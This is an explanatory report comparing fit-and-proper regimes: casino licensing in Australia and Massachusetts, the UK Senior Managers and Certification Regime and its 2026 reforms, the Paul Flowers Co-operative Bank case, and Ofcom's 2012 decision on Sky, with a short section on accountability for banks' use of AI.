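Later that year a royal commission in Victoria found Crown unsuitable to run its much larger Melbourne casino. It recommended against cancelling the licence at once, because that would harm the state's economy and innocent people. Victoria instead installed a special manager for two years, who could see the casino's records, attend its board meetings and give it directions. Crown would lose the licence after those two years unless the regulator was satisfied that it had become suitable. The state also moved to limit Packer's stake. In 2022 the American investment firm Blackstone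 bought the whole company, including his shares, and in 2024 Victoria's regulator found Crown suitable again.

Victoria's special manager had much more power than the monitor in Massachusetts, and Victoria's deadline made the threat of losing the licence more credible. Massachusetts had already declared Wynn Resorts suitable when it appointed a monitor, so a bad report would have forced the Commission to start its assessment again. Victoria had found Crown unsuitable, and Crown had to earn a reversal of that finding.

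Star Entertainment, Crown's rival in Sydney, shows how long such an arrangement can last. An inquiry found Star unsuitable in 2022, and the New South Wales regulator suspended its licence but appointed a manager so that the casino could stay open. A second inquiry in 2024 found that Star was still unsuitable, and the regulator again kept the casino open under the manager. This protected jobs, but by 2025 Star was running short of money and turned to new investors, led by the American casino company Bally's, for a rescue.

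### Why regulators rarely close a casino

When Massachusetts made its decision in April 2019, Wynn Resorts was due to open a $2.6 billion complex in June, with an expected 5,800 employees. The state House of Representatives had just passed a budget that counted on revenue from the complex, and the Speaker wanted it to open on time. Many observers therefore expected a fine and conditions. The commissioners said they had acted on the evidence and met their duty to be fair, and nothing in their order proves otherwise. Still, they wrote that it was "now in the interest of the Commonwealth" for the company to run a successful casino.

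There are good reasons for this reluctance. Closing the casino would have punished thousands of people who had concealed nothing, including employees like those the Commission said the company had put at risk. The people responsible have also often left by the time a scandal becomes public, so closure would punish their successors instead.

Regulators can also remove a casino's owner without closing the casino. Hilton's Atlantic City casino and the Stardust both passed to new owners, and a finding against Wynn Resorts could also have forced a sale of the Everett casino. A forced sale takes the business from the old owner and preserves most of the jobs, but it requires a buyer whom the regulator trusts and who can pay, and it risks a lawsuit. Fines, monitors and changes of leadership are easier to impose. A company with thousands of employees can therefore expect to keep its licence if it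 removes the people the regulator objects to, which weakens the threat of revocation.

In 2024 Wynn Resorts forfeited $130 million to end a federal investigation into illegal money reaching gamblers at its Las Vegas casino, according to ABC News' *Wynn Resorts paying $130M for letting illegal money reach gamblers*. Nevada fined the company in a separate case in 2025. Both cases concerned the handling of money, so they are poor evidence of whether the 2019 conditions made its employees safer.

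### Could an earlier review have found out?

Massachusetts had investigated Wynn Resorts in 2013, and its commissioners had unanimously found the applicant suitable. *Wynn MA LLC Suitability*, the investigators' report to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission, has about 40 pages on who had owned the land for the casino, 26 on the company's business in Macau, and seven on its casino operations in Las Vegas, where the alleged misconduct took place. Those priorities make sense for a regulator worried about corruption and organised crime. None of the headings under "significant issues" concerns how the company treated its staff.

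The 2019 investigators believed that the executives' secrecy had made the allegations "exceedingly difficult, if not impossible" to detect by typical regulatory means. They had some reason to be generous to their predecessors at the same Commission, but the secrecy was real. Wynn had used personal funds for the settlements he admitted to, so the company's accounts might have shown nothing. A check of his own accounts might have turned up a $7.5 million payment, if it went back far enough and the payment was recognisable as a settlement.

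The Commission might have done better to ask about settlements than to search for them. According to the Charlestown Patriot-Bridge, the company said it had kept quiet about the $7.5 million settlement on its lawyers' advice, and the Commission did not find substantial evidence that anyone had wilfully given it false information in 2013. A specific question about every settlement with an employee, including any that an executive had paid personally, would have made the settlement much harder to conceal. Executives could still have lied, but a lie to a regulator is much easier to punish than an omission.

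The Wall Street Journal had no power to demand documents or testimony, yet it found dozens of sources. CNN's *Wynn Resorts hit with record fine for ignoring Steve Wynn misconduct allegations* (2019) attributes Wynn's departure to the newspaper's investigation. An applicant's references and former employers are unlikely to know how he treats junior staff such as manicurists. Confidential interviews with those staff would have given investigators a better chance of finding out, though some employees had signed settlements, and others may have been less willing to talk in 2013 than in 2018.

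## How do UK regulators vet bank executives and owners?

The Massachusetts commissioners struggled to decide how much blame Matt Maddox deserved for failures that began under his boss. UK regulators had similar trouble with bankers after the 2008 financial crisis, so Parliament made banks record in advance which executive is responsible for what.

The resulting rules are the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), which has applied to banks since 2016. Two regulators run it, and banks answer to both. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets.

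### Why Parliament replaced the old regime

Bankers previously came under the Approved Persons regime. The FSA, the main regulator until 2013, approved people for a list of jobs but did not insist on a clear record of each person's responsibilities. When a bank failed, an executive could say that he had not known about the problem or that a committee had made the decision. The FSA also approved Paul Flowers, who had little banking experience, to chair the Co-operative Bank.

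The LIBOR scandal exposed another gap. LIBOR was a benchmark interest rate used in contracts around the world and calculated from banks' own estimates of their borrowing costs. Some banks submitted false estimates to benefit their traders or to look healthier than they were. Some of the employees involved had never needed the FSA's approval, so the regulator had little power over them as individuals.

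After regulators fined Barclays over LIBOR in 2012, Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of MPs and peers. In its final report, *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), the Commission concluded that the Approved Persons regime had given only an illusion of control over individuals. It wanted banks to assign each key responsibility to a named senior person, and enforceable standards of conduct to cover a much wider group of staff. The FCA traced the replacement regime to that report and to the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. The FCA and PRA set out detailed plans in *Strengthening accountability in banking* (2014).

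The new regime has three parts. People in the top roles, known as Senior Management Functions (SMFs), need a regulator's approval before they start. Under the Certification Regime, the bank itself must confirm every year that less senior staff who could cause significant harm, such as traders, are fit and proper. Conduct rules apply to almost everyone who works at the bank.

### Approving a chief executive

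Suppose a large UK bank wants to appoint Ms Hale, the invented applicant with two accusers and no surviving emails, as its chief executive. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act, the bank may ask regulators to approve her only if it is satisfied that she is fit and proper, taking account of her qualifications, training, competence and personal characteristics.

The bank asks everyone who has employed the candidate in the past six years for a regulatory reference, which is a standard form. A former employer must disclose any disciplinary action for breaking the conduct rules and any conclusion that the candidate was not fit and proper. If it later discovers misconduct that would have changed its answer, it must send a correction. Since April 2026, employers have had four weeks to reply instead of six, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026). The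 bank also obtains a criminal records check, which now stays valid for six months rather than three. It can skip that check if the candidate already holds a senior management role in the same group.

Neither check would reliably turn up the allegation against Ms Hale. She ran the payments firm eight years ago, too long ago for the bank to need a reference, and the police closed the case without charging her. A past investigation is relevant to her fitness, so she ought to disclose it, but the bank and the regulators might have to rely on her to do so. Nevada's agents, by contrast, would interview her former employers.

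If the bank still wants Ms Hale, it writes a statement of responsibilities setting out the parts of the business she will answer for. It also keeps a map showing how its senior managers' duties fit together. The regulators require banks to give certain responsibilities, such as controls against financial crime, to a named senior manager. If something goes wrong, these documents make it harder for Ms Hale to say that the failure was somebody else's job, but they don't help anyone decide whether she is honest.

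The PRA leads on the application, and the FCA must consent before any final decision, according to the Bank of England's *Senior Managers Regime*. The regulators may interview Ms Hale, and are more likely to for the top job at a large bank than for a minor post. They can approve her, approve her with conditions or for a limited time, or refuse. Before refusing, a regulator must issue a warning with its reasons, and either Ms Hale or the bank can take a refusal to an independent tribunal. She would have more protection than a casino applicant in Nevada, who cannot read the investigators' report or appeal to the courts.

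The regulators usually decide within the legal limit of three months. According to figures the FCA published with the April 2026 reforms, it met the limit for 99.7% of applications and the PRA met it for all of them. The government wants to cut the limit to two months, which the FCA already meets in 94.7% of cases and the PRA in 98%. A decision counted as on time can still take longer than the limit, because the clock stops while a regulator waits for information.

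A bank that unexpectedly loses a senior manager can also fill the post temporarily without pre-approval. The replacement used to need approval within 12 weeks, but since April 2026 the bank has had 12 weeks to apply, and the replacement can stay until the regulator decides. Someone the regulators eventually reject could therefore do a senior job for almost six months, or longer if the regulator's deadline is paused. Nevada takes a similar risk when it lets a new casino executive start work while under review.

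### What makes a banker fit and proper?

The FCA sets out its criteria in the FIT part of its handbook under three headings: honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness.

Under the first heading, the FCA considers convictions, adverse findings by courts, past investigations, dismissals, and whether the person has been truthful with regulators. A conviction does not automatically disqualify anyone, so the UK is closer to Nevada than to New Jersey. When Massachusetts vetted Wynn Resorts in 2013, its investigators had no heading for how the company treated its staff. A UK regulator would now find the treatment of staff harder to overlook, because FCA guidance that took effect in September 2026 explains how bullying and harassment can count against someone.

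Competence is judged against the job, so experience that qualifies somebody to run a small lender may not be enough for an international bank. The test of financial soundness is fairly narrow. The FCA asks about bankruptcy and unpaid court debts, but it does not normally ask for a statement of assets, and being poor does not count against a candidate. Nevada's agents, by contrast, go through all of a casino applicant's bank accounts to look for hidden backers.

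Once approved, Ms Hale must follow the conduct rules. Nearly all staff must act with integrity, due skill and care, be open with regulators, treat customers fairly, observe proper standards of market conduct and, where the bank serves retail customers, act to deliver good outcomes for them. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is effectively controlled and complies with the rules, and that they delegate only to suitable people and oversee them. They must also disclose anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know, a duty that was at issue in the case of Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays.

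Senior managers are also subject to a "duty of responsibility." To penalise Ms Hale under it, a regulator must show that the bank broke a rule, that she was responsible for the activity where the breach occurred, and that she failed to take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. What is reasonable depends on what she knew or should have known, how long she had been in the job and whether she had delegated sensibly. The regulator can then fine her, censure her publicly or ban her from the industry.

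The Commission had wanted a tougher rule. Under the 2013 Act, a senior manager would have been guilty of misconduct whenever the bank broke the rules in her area, unless she could show that she had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament replaced that presumption in 2016, and the regulator now has to prove that she failed to take those steps. In the UK, the burden of proof is therefore on the banker when she applies for the job and on the regulator when it wants to punish her. This is easier to defend than Nevada's single standard, because a fine or a ban takes away something she already has.

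### Who may own a bank?

Part XII of the Financial Services and Markets Act sets a separate test for shareholders. Buyers must notify the PRA and wait for its approval before acquiring 10% or more of the shares or votes in a bank or its parent company, or a smaller stake that would give them significant influence over the bank's management. They need fresh approval before their holding reaches 20%, 30% or 50%. Completing a purchase without approval is a criminal offence.

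The PRA has 60 working days to decide once it has a complete notice, though it can pause the clock to ask for more information. It considers:

- the buyer's reputation and financial soundness;
- the reputation, knowledge, skills and experience of anyone who will run the bank as a result;
- whether the bank would still be able to meet its regulatory requirements, and whether the new group would be possible to supervise;
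- any reasonable suspicion of money laundering or terrorist financing.

The PRA may object only if it has reasonable grounds under those criteria or the buyer's information is incomplete. If it misses the deadline, the purchase counts as approved. For a chief executive, the regulators must be satisfied that the person is fit, and a missed deadline does not count as approval. Ms Hale might therefore be refused as chief executive but accepted as a shareholder on the same doubtful evidence. The better justification for this difference is that an objection stops a sale between two private parties, and that banks need to be able to raise money from investors without long uncertainty. Risk is a weaker justification, since a dominant shareholder can often choose the chief executive.

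The Act lets a UK regulator object to an existing controller on the same grounds as a new one, without waiting for another purchase. This addresses the problem that led the ECB to lose the Berlusconi case. The regulator can also restrict the votes attached to the shares and ask a court to order their sale.

The UK's 10% threshold is looser than New Jersey's rules for some investors and stricter for others. A person who owns 8% of a casino's parent company would normally have to qualify in New Jersey, but the same stake in a UK bank needs approval only if it brings significant influence or the holder is acting together with others. A passive fund with 20% needs approval in the UK but is exempt in New Jersey.

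### The 2026 reforms

The PRA says in its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) that the regime is "widely regarded" as having made financial firms safer and sounder, and the FCA reports that respondents to a 2023 discussion paper broadly agreed that it is effective. These are the opinions of supervisors and of an industry they supervise, and they do not measure how many unsuitable people the regime has kept out. Firms also complained about the cost of approvals and certification. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation 2025* (2025) proposed loosening the underlying law.

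The regulators made a first round of changes, Phase 1, in April and July 2026. Besides the new rules on references, criminal records checks and temporary cover, they raised by 30% some of the financial thresholds above which a firm faces the fullest requirements. They also removed overlapping certifications for people with more than one role, but did not change the fit-and-proper criteria.

Phase 2 would go much further. On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed abolishing the Certification Regime and replacing pre-approval with notification for some senior roles, in parallel consultation papers CP26/37 from the FCA and CP14/26 from the PRA (National Law Review, 2026). The consultations stay open until 22 January 2027, and the proposals also depend on Parliament passing the Financial Services and Markets Bill, introduced in May 2026. The regulators aim to publish final rules by 30 June 2027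 and bring them in about six months later, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026).

For a bank, the main changes would be as follows:

| People at the bank | Treatment under the October 2026 proposals |
|---|---|
| Chief executive, chair, and chiefs of finance, risk and operations | Still need approval |
| Head of internal audit, senior independent director, and chairs of the risk, audit, remuneration and nomination committees | Notification |
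| Heads of key business areas | Notification |
| Holders of the FCA's catch-all "other overall responsibility" role | Role abolished, with its duties passing to other senior managers |
| Certified staff below senior manager level | No annual certification, but the bank must take reasonable steps to use people of good repute and integrity |

Under notification, one of the bank's senior managers would be personally responsible for its checks on the candidate. The appointment would take effect on the candidate's start date or when the regulator acknowledged the notice, whichever was later. The regulators could still insist on approval in exceptional cases, such as serious concerns about how the firm was run. The conduct rules, the duty of responsibility and the fitness standards would still apply to notified managers, but the FCA would ask for less information about them, according to A&O Shearman's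 *The End Of Certification?* (2026).

The regulators estimate that the changes would save firms about £2 billion over ten years. According to the FCA figures in Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026), complying with the regime costs firms £434.5 million a year, and the changes would cut this by about 53%, or some £230 million. Abolishing certification accounts for £133 million of that saving. The regime covers about 139,000 people, so it currently costs roughly £3,100 per person a year. That doesn't seem excessive for people who can cause serious harm, but most of them never will, and an annual certificate may add little to what a good employer already knows.

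The regulators recognise that lighter rules may bring more risk but would not tolerate less careful vetting by firms, according to the National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026). Under lighter rules, a firm could appoint an unsuitable person whom a regulator would have rejected. Legal 500 reports that the PRA expects about 43% fewer applications for pre-approval, so many more people would be appointed after vetting by their employer alone.

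The change matters most for the chairs of the risk and audit committees, whose job includes challenging the chief executive. A domineering chief executive would prefer compliant people in those posts and may have some say in who is appointed. The regulators' power to insist on approval helps only if they already suspect something is wrong at the bank.

Abolishing certification would also weaken checks on staff at the level involved in the LIBOR scandal. Firms would no longer have to get regulatory references for people in roles that now need certification, so a trader dismissed for misconduct could more easily get a job at another firm. References would remain compulsory for senior managers, and the FCA is asking whether to keep some elements of certification.

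### Who answers for a bank's AI?

The regulators would keep pre-approval for chiefs of operations because of the risks from AI and cyber incidents, though they intend to reconsider this two years after the changes. In a review for the FCA's board, Sheldon Mills, an executive director at the regulator, considered, among other questions, how well the regime copes with AI. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) sorts uses of AI by how much is left for people to do. At one end, a person uses AI as a tool. Further along, the AI recommends and a person decides, or the AI prepares an action and a person authorises it. At the far end, the AI acts by itself within set limits while a person monitors the results.

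Mills found that the senior managers' rules work well when a person makes the decision. They are harder to apply when someone only authorises what an AI has prepared, and harder still when someone only monitors the AI, because a manager may struggle to show that she had meaningful control.

Suppose Ms Hale is a bank's chief of operations, and the bank uses another company's AI model to decide on loans. The supplier updates the model, and the model starts rejecting customers it should accept. If the bank has broken a rule, the regulator will ask what she did to prevent it. She has a good defence if she had the update tested and checked a sample of refusals, but a much weaker one if she relied on the supplier's assurances. Nobody has settled how much testing is enough for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day and whose workings the bank cannot inspect.

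Firms told Mills that they wanted clearer guidance on reasonable steps, though none argued for changing the basic model of accountability. The FCA has since published findings on good practice in the use of AI, but BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complains that they reveal little about what the regulator expects. Without clearer guidance, cautious managers may avoid useful systems, and others may learn what was reasonable only when the FCA investigates them.

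Mills also argues for holding individuals responsible. In a technological arms race, a firm might treat fines as a cost of growing quickly, and personal accountability could discourage that. The 2019 fines on Wynn Resorts were small relative to its revenue, which suggests he is right to doubt that corporate penalties are effective on their own.

The regime does not cover the companies that build the AI. UK financial regulation applies to firms that carry out particular activities, such as giving regulated investment advice, and supplying a general-purpose model to a bank is not one of them. In Ms Hale's case, the regulator could ban her from banking but would have no power over who runs the supplier. Consumers also use such models directly. About 26% of people in the review's research trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and few realised that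 they would not be able to seek compensation through the usual routes.

The Treasury can designate a supplier a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators then directly oversee the services it provides to financial firms, but they do not approve its chief executive or owners. Mills recommended that the FCA consider asking for stronger powers under that scheme and, within three to six months, review the effect of general-purpose AI models outside its remit. He did not propose a fit-and-proper test for the people who run the companies that make them.

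## Why was Paul Flowers approved to chair the Co-operative Bank?

Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister and Labour councillor, became chair of the Co-operative Bank in April 2010 with very little experience of banking. Three years later the bank announced that it was £1.5 billion short of capital, which a bank needs to absorb losses. MPs on the House of Commons Treasury Committee treated his appointment as further proof that the Approved Persons regime did not work.

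The FSA never approved Flowers as chair. It approved him as a non-executive director in May 2009, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2018), which banned him from the industry, explains that chairs did not then need separate approval. The FSA met him before he took over and could probably have stopped him, because candidates for senior posts nearly always withdrew if it expressed concerns. Instead, it wrote to him and the bank that he would benefit from knowing more about the technical side of banking.

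### How the Co-operative chose him

The Co-operative Group, a mutual that ran food shops and funeral homes, owned the whole bank and appointed its chair. In *Failings in management and governance*, a review commissioned by the Group and the bank, Sir Christopher Kelly (2014) describes how members reached the Group's board. About 250,000 of the 7.6 million members took part in elections for some 500 seats on area committees. The committees elected 100 of their members to regional boards and 15 of those 100 to the Group board, where five representatives of independent co-operative societies joined them.

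Candidates had to serve two years at each of the lower levels, so few people were eligible. Lord Myners, who reviewed the Group's governance, counted 35 candidates for the 15 seats, according to Channel 4 News (2014). The directors included an engineer, a plasterer and a retired deputy head teacher. Kelly thought people elected this way might represent members well but were unlikely to have much business experience.

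Flowers suited this system because he had sat on the boards of co-operative, religious, local authority and charitable organisations, sometimes as chair. The FCA reports that he was one of four candidates for the bank job. He took a psychometric test, and the Group's chair and two other Group directors interviewed him. The boards of the Group and the bank both approved him, and Flowers called the process "rigorous and considerable". But his interviewers came from a board on which most regional members had little or no senior commercial experience, so they may not have been able to test his knowledge of banking.

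The Treasury Committee (2014) concluded that the Co-operative chose Flowers because he could handle the Group's internal politics and chair a board. It heard evidence that he did both well, but considered these skills the wrong basis for choosing a bank's chair.

### What the FSA asked

Two relatively junior officials interviewed Flowers for the directorship in 2009. Clive Adamson, the FSA director responsible for large retail banking groups, decided to see him personally before he became chair, although the rules did not require it. Adamson described the meeting in *Project Verde* (2014), a transcript of his evidence to MPs on the Treasury Committee. He remembered it taking place in May 2010, but the FCA dates it to March, before the appointment.

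Adamson and two colleagues met Flowers for between an hour and an hour and a half. Adamson asked how Flowers would run the board, how he would work with the chief executive, and what the bank's main problems were. They discussed its capital, its large programme of internal change, and its recent merger with Britannia, a building society. Flowers seemed to understand the issues in outline but agreed that he had not mastered the technical detail. The FSA gave him no written questions and, as far as Adamson knew, saw no evidence that the Co-operative had itself checked Flowers's suitability.

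Adamson was more worried about the board than about Flowers's knowledge. The board had 22 members after the merger, and he wanted a chair who could control it. He thought the executives ran the bank and a non-executive chair ran only the board. Corporate governance guidance partly supported him. It recommended that a chair have both financial experience and a record of leading boards, but put more weight on leading boards and suggested training for anyone who lacked financial experience.

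Still, Adamson accepted that Flowers knew less about banking than any other chair or deputy chair he had seen put forward, and that he had known this at the time. Mark Garnier, an MP on the committee, pointed out that a forceful chair who did not understand banks could lead a large, disorganised board in the wrong direction. Adamson agreed that this could have been a problem, but stood by his decision given what he had known in 2010.

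### The two deputies

To make up for his inexperience, Flowers agreed to have two deputy chairs, Rodney Baker-Bates and David Davies, who knew more about finance. Adamson recalled that Flowers had suggested both the idea and the names. The FSA did not make the arrangement a formal condition, and Adamson could not recall another bank that had used deputies in this way. Adamson had no contact with either deputy until Baker-Bates asked to see him in July 2012.

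By then the bank was trying to buy 632 branches from Lloyds Banking Group, in a deal known as Project Verde. Both deputies voted against it, but the rest of the board overruled them. Baker-Bates told Adamson that the deal was a step too far. One deputy told Kelly that he had resigned over it, and the other said he had tried to. The bank negotiated for another nine months, then withdrew because it did not have enough capital.

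The deputies gave the board the expert opinion it lacked, but they had only two votes and couldn't do the chair's job for him. A chair sets the agenda and is responsible for getting directors accurate information in time, which is difficult for someone who can't tell when an important number is missing.

The FSA already knew most of what Baker-Bates warned it about. Andrew Bailey, who led the FSA's prudential supervision, had raised the same concerns with the bank and expected it to resolve them before the regulators would consider the deal. The Treasury Committee thought this approach was reasonable, and noted that neither deputy, in his exit interview, had recommended stopping the deal.

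Baker-Bates was also a former chair of Britannia, whose loans later caused much of the damage to the Co-operative Bank. Kelly thought the bank might have dealt with those loans more actively if its chief executive, Neville Richardson, had not been running Britannia when it made them. A deputy with no connection to Britannia might have been better placed to press Richardson about them.

### How much of the loss was his?

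The bank signed a merger agreement with Britannia in January 2009, four months before Flowers joined the board, and completed the merger that August, eight months before he became chair. It took on £3.7 billion of Britannia's corporate loans, mostly on commercial property, after what Kelly called "cursory" checks. The bank reduced the loans' value by £284 million to allow for losses, but by June 2013 it had written off £802 million. Kelly found that the property loans accounted for the largest single part of the capital shortfall. Richardson told MPs that the loans were in reasonable condition when he left in 2011, but Kelly replied that without the merger the bank would never have held loans so far outside its normal appetite for risk.

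The other large losses also originated before Flowers became chair. The bank had started replacing its computer systems in 2008, and the failed project added almost £300 million to the shortfall. It had also mis-sold payment protection insurance, mostly before the merger, and by mid-2013 had set aside £269 million for the cost. Regulators meanwhile raised the bank's capital requirement from £1.9 billion in 2009 to £3.4 billion in January 2013, although the two figures are not strictly comparable.

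Flowers therefore bears little responsibility for the decisions that caused most of the losses, but he bears more for what the board failed to notice while he was chair. In October 2010, for example, executives gave the board a three-year plan and warned in an appendix that if the bank could not restructure certain bonds inherited from Britannia, it would lose £213 million in 2011 and its capital would fall below the expected level. The board did not respond. Kelly concluded that it either had not understood the warning or had not seen how much it mattered.

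A chair who knew banking might have stopped the meeting to discuss that appendix. Kelly thought earlier action might only have brought the crisis forward, but that it might also have allowed the Group to keep control of the bank. As it was, bondholders covered much of the shortfall and the Group's stake fell from 100% to 30%.

Flowers was also one of about 20 directors, and the bank's problems lasted longer than his chairmanship. The Bank of England's *PRA censures Co-operative Bank for serious risk management and transparency failings* (2015) dates the failings from July 2009 to December 2013, ending more than six months after he left. The Treasury Committee's chairman, Andrew Tyrie, blamed the bank's leadership most, but also criticised the FSA and the auditor, KPMG, for finding the shortfall too late.

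The PRA commissioned a separate review of the regulators' own work, *Independent Review of the Prudential Supervision of The Co-operative Bank Plc*, from Zelmer (2019), a former Bank of Canada official. He concluded that the FSA's approach had left the bank "relatively defenceless", as quoted in the Financial Reporter's *Long-awaited Co-Op Bank report reveals regulatory failures*. He also suggested that outsiders check the key figures banks send to regulators, according to Jones (2019) in *Co-op Bank report urges independent capital checks on banks*. Such checks could have done more to expose the losses than a better chair, because even an experienced chair would have had to rely on the bank's management information, which Kelly found was often late, unclear or wrong.

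### What the FSA could have known

Flowers left the bank in June 2013, and the Treasury Committee questioned him that November. Tyrie said afterwards that Flowers had not known the bank's size even to within an order of magnitude. The bank and Britannia had combined assets of about £50 billion when they merged.

Three days after the hearing, Flowers possessed cocaine, methamphetamine and ketamine. According to The Guardian, a hidden camera recorded him paying £300 for drugs, and the Mail on Sunday published the film. He was convicted of possessing the three drugs in May 2014, and magistrates fined him £400.

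In 2018 the FCA banned Flowers from working in financial services. It found that he had used his work phone to call a premium-rate chat line in 2011, and his work email to exchange sexually explicit messages and discuss illegal drugs in 2012 and 2013. It also relied on his drugs conviction. Flowers apologised for the calls and accepted that the emails broke the bank's computer policy. He said he had been under pressure from difficult personal circumstances, but the FCA did not accept this as a justification.

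In a later and more serious case, Flowers pleaded guilty in July 2024 to 18 counts of fraud against Margaret Jarvis, an elderly friend who had given him power of attorney and named him as executor of her will. He stole from her before and after she died, in what the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS, 2025) described as a systematic fraud lasting six years. A judge jailed him for three years in February 2025. The prosecution put the total at more than £180,000 but accepted a plea in which he admitted taking just under £100,000, according to Salford Now's *Disgraced former bank boss ordered to pay back 184k* (2025). In September 2025 the court made a confiscation order for £184,862 (CPS, 2025).

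The FSA could not have found most of this in 2010, because the earliest misconduct in the FCA's notice dates from May 2011, more than a year after Flowers became chair. The FSA did know about a spent conviction from 1981, which had nothing to do with money, but decided it was irrelevant to the job and did not ask him about it. Adamson complained that nobody who knew Flowers had warned the FSA about him. That suggests some people may have had concerns, but it does not establish what they knew in 2010.

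The bank itself had a better chance to alert the FSA. It gave Flowers a formal warning about his expensive phone calls in July 2011, almost two years before he left, but according to Adamson, nobody at the bank told the FSA about his misconduct. Flowers would probably not have lost his job over the calls alone, but a report of them might have prompted the FSA to look at him again.

His lack of competence, by contrast, was obvious in advance. Adamson said there was "no hiding" it, and the FSA's letter after the meeting referred to it. But the FCA based the ban entirely on his integrity and reputation. It would have been awkward for the regulator to ban him for inexperience it had known about and accepted.

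Flowers's poor performance before MPs in 2013 is weaker evidence of what the FSA should have noticed. Adamson insisted that Flowers had been far more articulate and coherent in 2010, though he may have said this to defend himself. Either way, Flowers's career was enough to show that he lacked the experience for the job.

### Would today's rules have stopped him?

Adamson and Bailey both said that regulators would no longer accept a chair with so little financial experience. Adamson told MPs in January 2014, two years before the SM&CR began, that regulators would have essentially the same information about Flowers as before but would now insist on experience in financial services. The FSA could have insisted on this in 2010 without a new law.

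The SM&CR would still have made a refusal more likely. Flowers would have needed approval as chair, so the regulators would have had to decide whether he was competent for that job. In 2010 they had already approved him as an ordinary director, and their only further check was an optional meeting. Under the SM&CR they could also have made the appointment of deputies a formal condition of approval, though the rest of the board could still have outvoted the deputies.

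The bank's own assessment would probably have changed little, because the Co-operative was already satisfied with Flowers after a selection process it took seriously. Personal responsibility might have made him think harder about accepting the job, but it would have put less pressure on the Group directors who chose him, because the Group only owned the bank.

References would have been the least useful part of the regime in 2010, because much of Flowers's experience came from elected and charitable roles rather than employment, and no referee could have reported misconduct that had not yet happened. References would have been more useful to the next bank that considered hiring him. That bank could have learned of the 2011 warning if the Co-operative Bank had treated the phone calls as a breach of the conduct rules.

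## How did Ofcom judge Sky and the Murdochs?

A bank regulator that doubts a proposed chair can reject that person without acting against the bank. Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting in the UK, can only judge the licensee, which is usually a company, and not its individual directors. If it finds the licensee unfit, it must revoke the licence. In 2012 Ofcom had to decide whether phone hacking at the Murdoch family's newspapers made Sky, a satellite broadcaster the family partly owned, unfit to broadcast.

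Ofcom's duty comes from section 3(3) of the Broadcasting Acts of 1990 and 1996. Ofcom may not grant a licence unless it is satisfied that the applicant is fit and proper. If it is no longer satisfied about an existing licensee, it must do all it can to ensure that the licensee does not keep the licence. Unlike the ECB in Berlusconi's case, Ofcom therefore doesn't have to wait for somebody to buy shares or change jobs.

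### Whose conduct counts?

Journalists at the News of the World, a Sunday tabloid, had hacked into people's voicemail. The paper's publisher belonged to News Corporation, which also owned about 40% of Sky's parent company. Rupert Murdoch was chairman and chief executive of News Corporation. His son James, who was also chairman of Sky, became executive chairman of the newspaper business around the start of 2008.

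Ofcom's *Decision under section 3(3) of the Broadcasting Act 1990* (2012) found no evidence that Sky had taken part in the wrongdoing at the newspapers. Ofcom still considered that wrongdoing relevant, because otherwise a broadcaster or its owners could commit very serious offences unrelated to television without risking the licence. The US regulator has taken a narrower view.

Ofcom first identified who could influence Sky, including any director or large shareholder. It then considered whether those people were implicated in the wrongdoing at Sky's sister company, and whether they had enough influence to make Sky itself unfit. It did not treat the sister company's misconduct as Sky's own. The High Court of Australia took a similar approach to Alan Bond, but Bond dominated his companies, while the Murdochs shared power at Sky with other directors and shareholders.

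### What James Murdoch did not ask

Ofcom relied mostly on evidence others had gathered. It used material published by a Commons committee and by the Leveson Inquiry into the press, and the newspaper company voluntarily handed over documents from civil lawsuits.

In June 2008, James Murdoch had approved a settlement with Gordon Taylor, who was suing over phone hacking. The company paid at least £425,000 in damages, 70% more than the highest figure its barrister thought likely. Murdoch knew that new evidence had persuaded his lawyers to settle, but he did not ask to see the evidence or the barrister's opinion. Two senior colleagues disagreed with him about what they had told him. Ofcom did not decide who was right, since the three might have misunderstood one another, misremembered or lied. One colleague had also forwarded him an email chain that should have worried him. He said he had not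 read to the end of it, and Ofcom had no evidence that he had.

James Murdoch had further warnings. In July 2009 the Guardian reported the settlement and evidence that other journalists were involved, but he left the response to an incoming chief executive. In February 2010 the Commons committee accused the company of "collective amnesia". He read its report but again left the response to others.

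Ofcom concluded that James Murdoch's conduct "repeatedly fell short" of what it expected of a chief executive and chairman. It found no reasonable basis to conclude that he had known of widespread crime, joined in a cover-up or deliberately done wrong. Murdoch apologised and acknowledged that he could have asked more questions. The case resembles that of Matt Maddox at Wynn Resorts, who also failed to follow up warnings. Ofcom, too, treated the failure partly as one of competence, but it also questioned Murdoch's attitude to possible wrongdoing in companies he was responsible for.

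Ofcom found no reasonable basis to conclude that Rupert Murdoch had acted inappropriately over hacking, concealment or corruption. In May 2012, a majority of the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee had declared him unfit to run a major international company, though other members refused to support that conclusion. The MPs' opinion had no legal effect, whereas Ofcom's decision could have closed a broadcaster, and Ofcom would have had to defend it in court.

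### Why Sky kept its licences

James Murdoch had stopped chairing Sky five months before Ofcom's decision in September 2012 and was then one of its 14 directors. Only three of the others had roles linked to News Corporation, and Ofcom expected the independent directors to be capable of effective oversight. News Corporation's conduct was also relevant because it owned 40% of Sky, but Ofcom found no reasonable basis to conclude that either the company or Rupert Murdoch had acted inappropriately. Sky also had a good record of following broadcasting rules from 2006 to 2012, for which Ofcom gave James Murdoch some of the credit. Digital TV Europe's *Ofcom Sky is fit and proper* (2012) reported that Sky welcomed the decision and said it was committed to high standards of governance.

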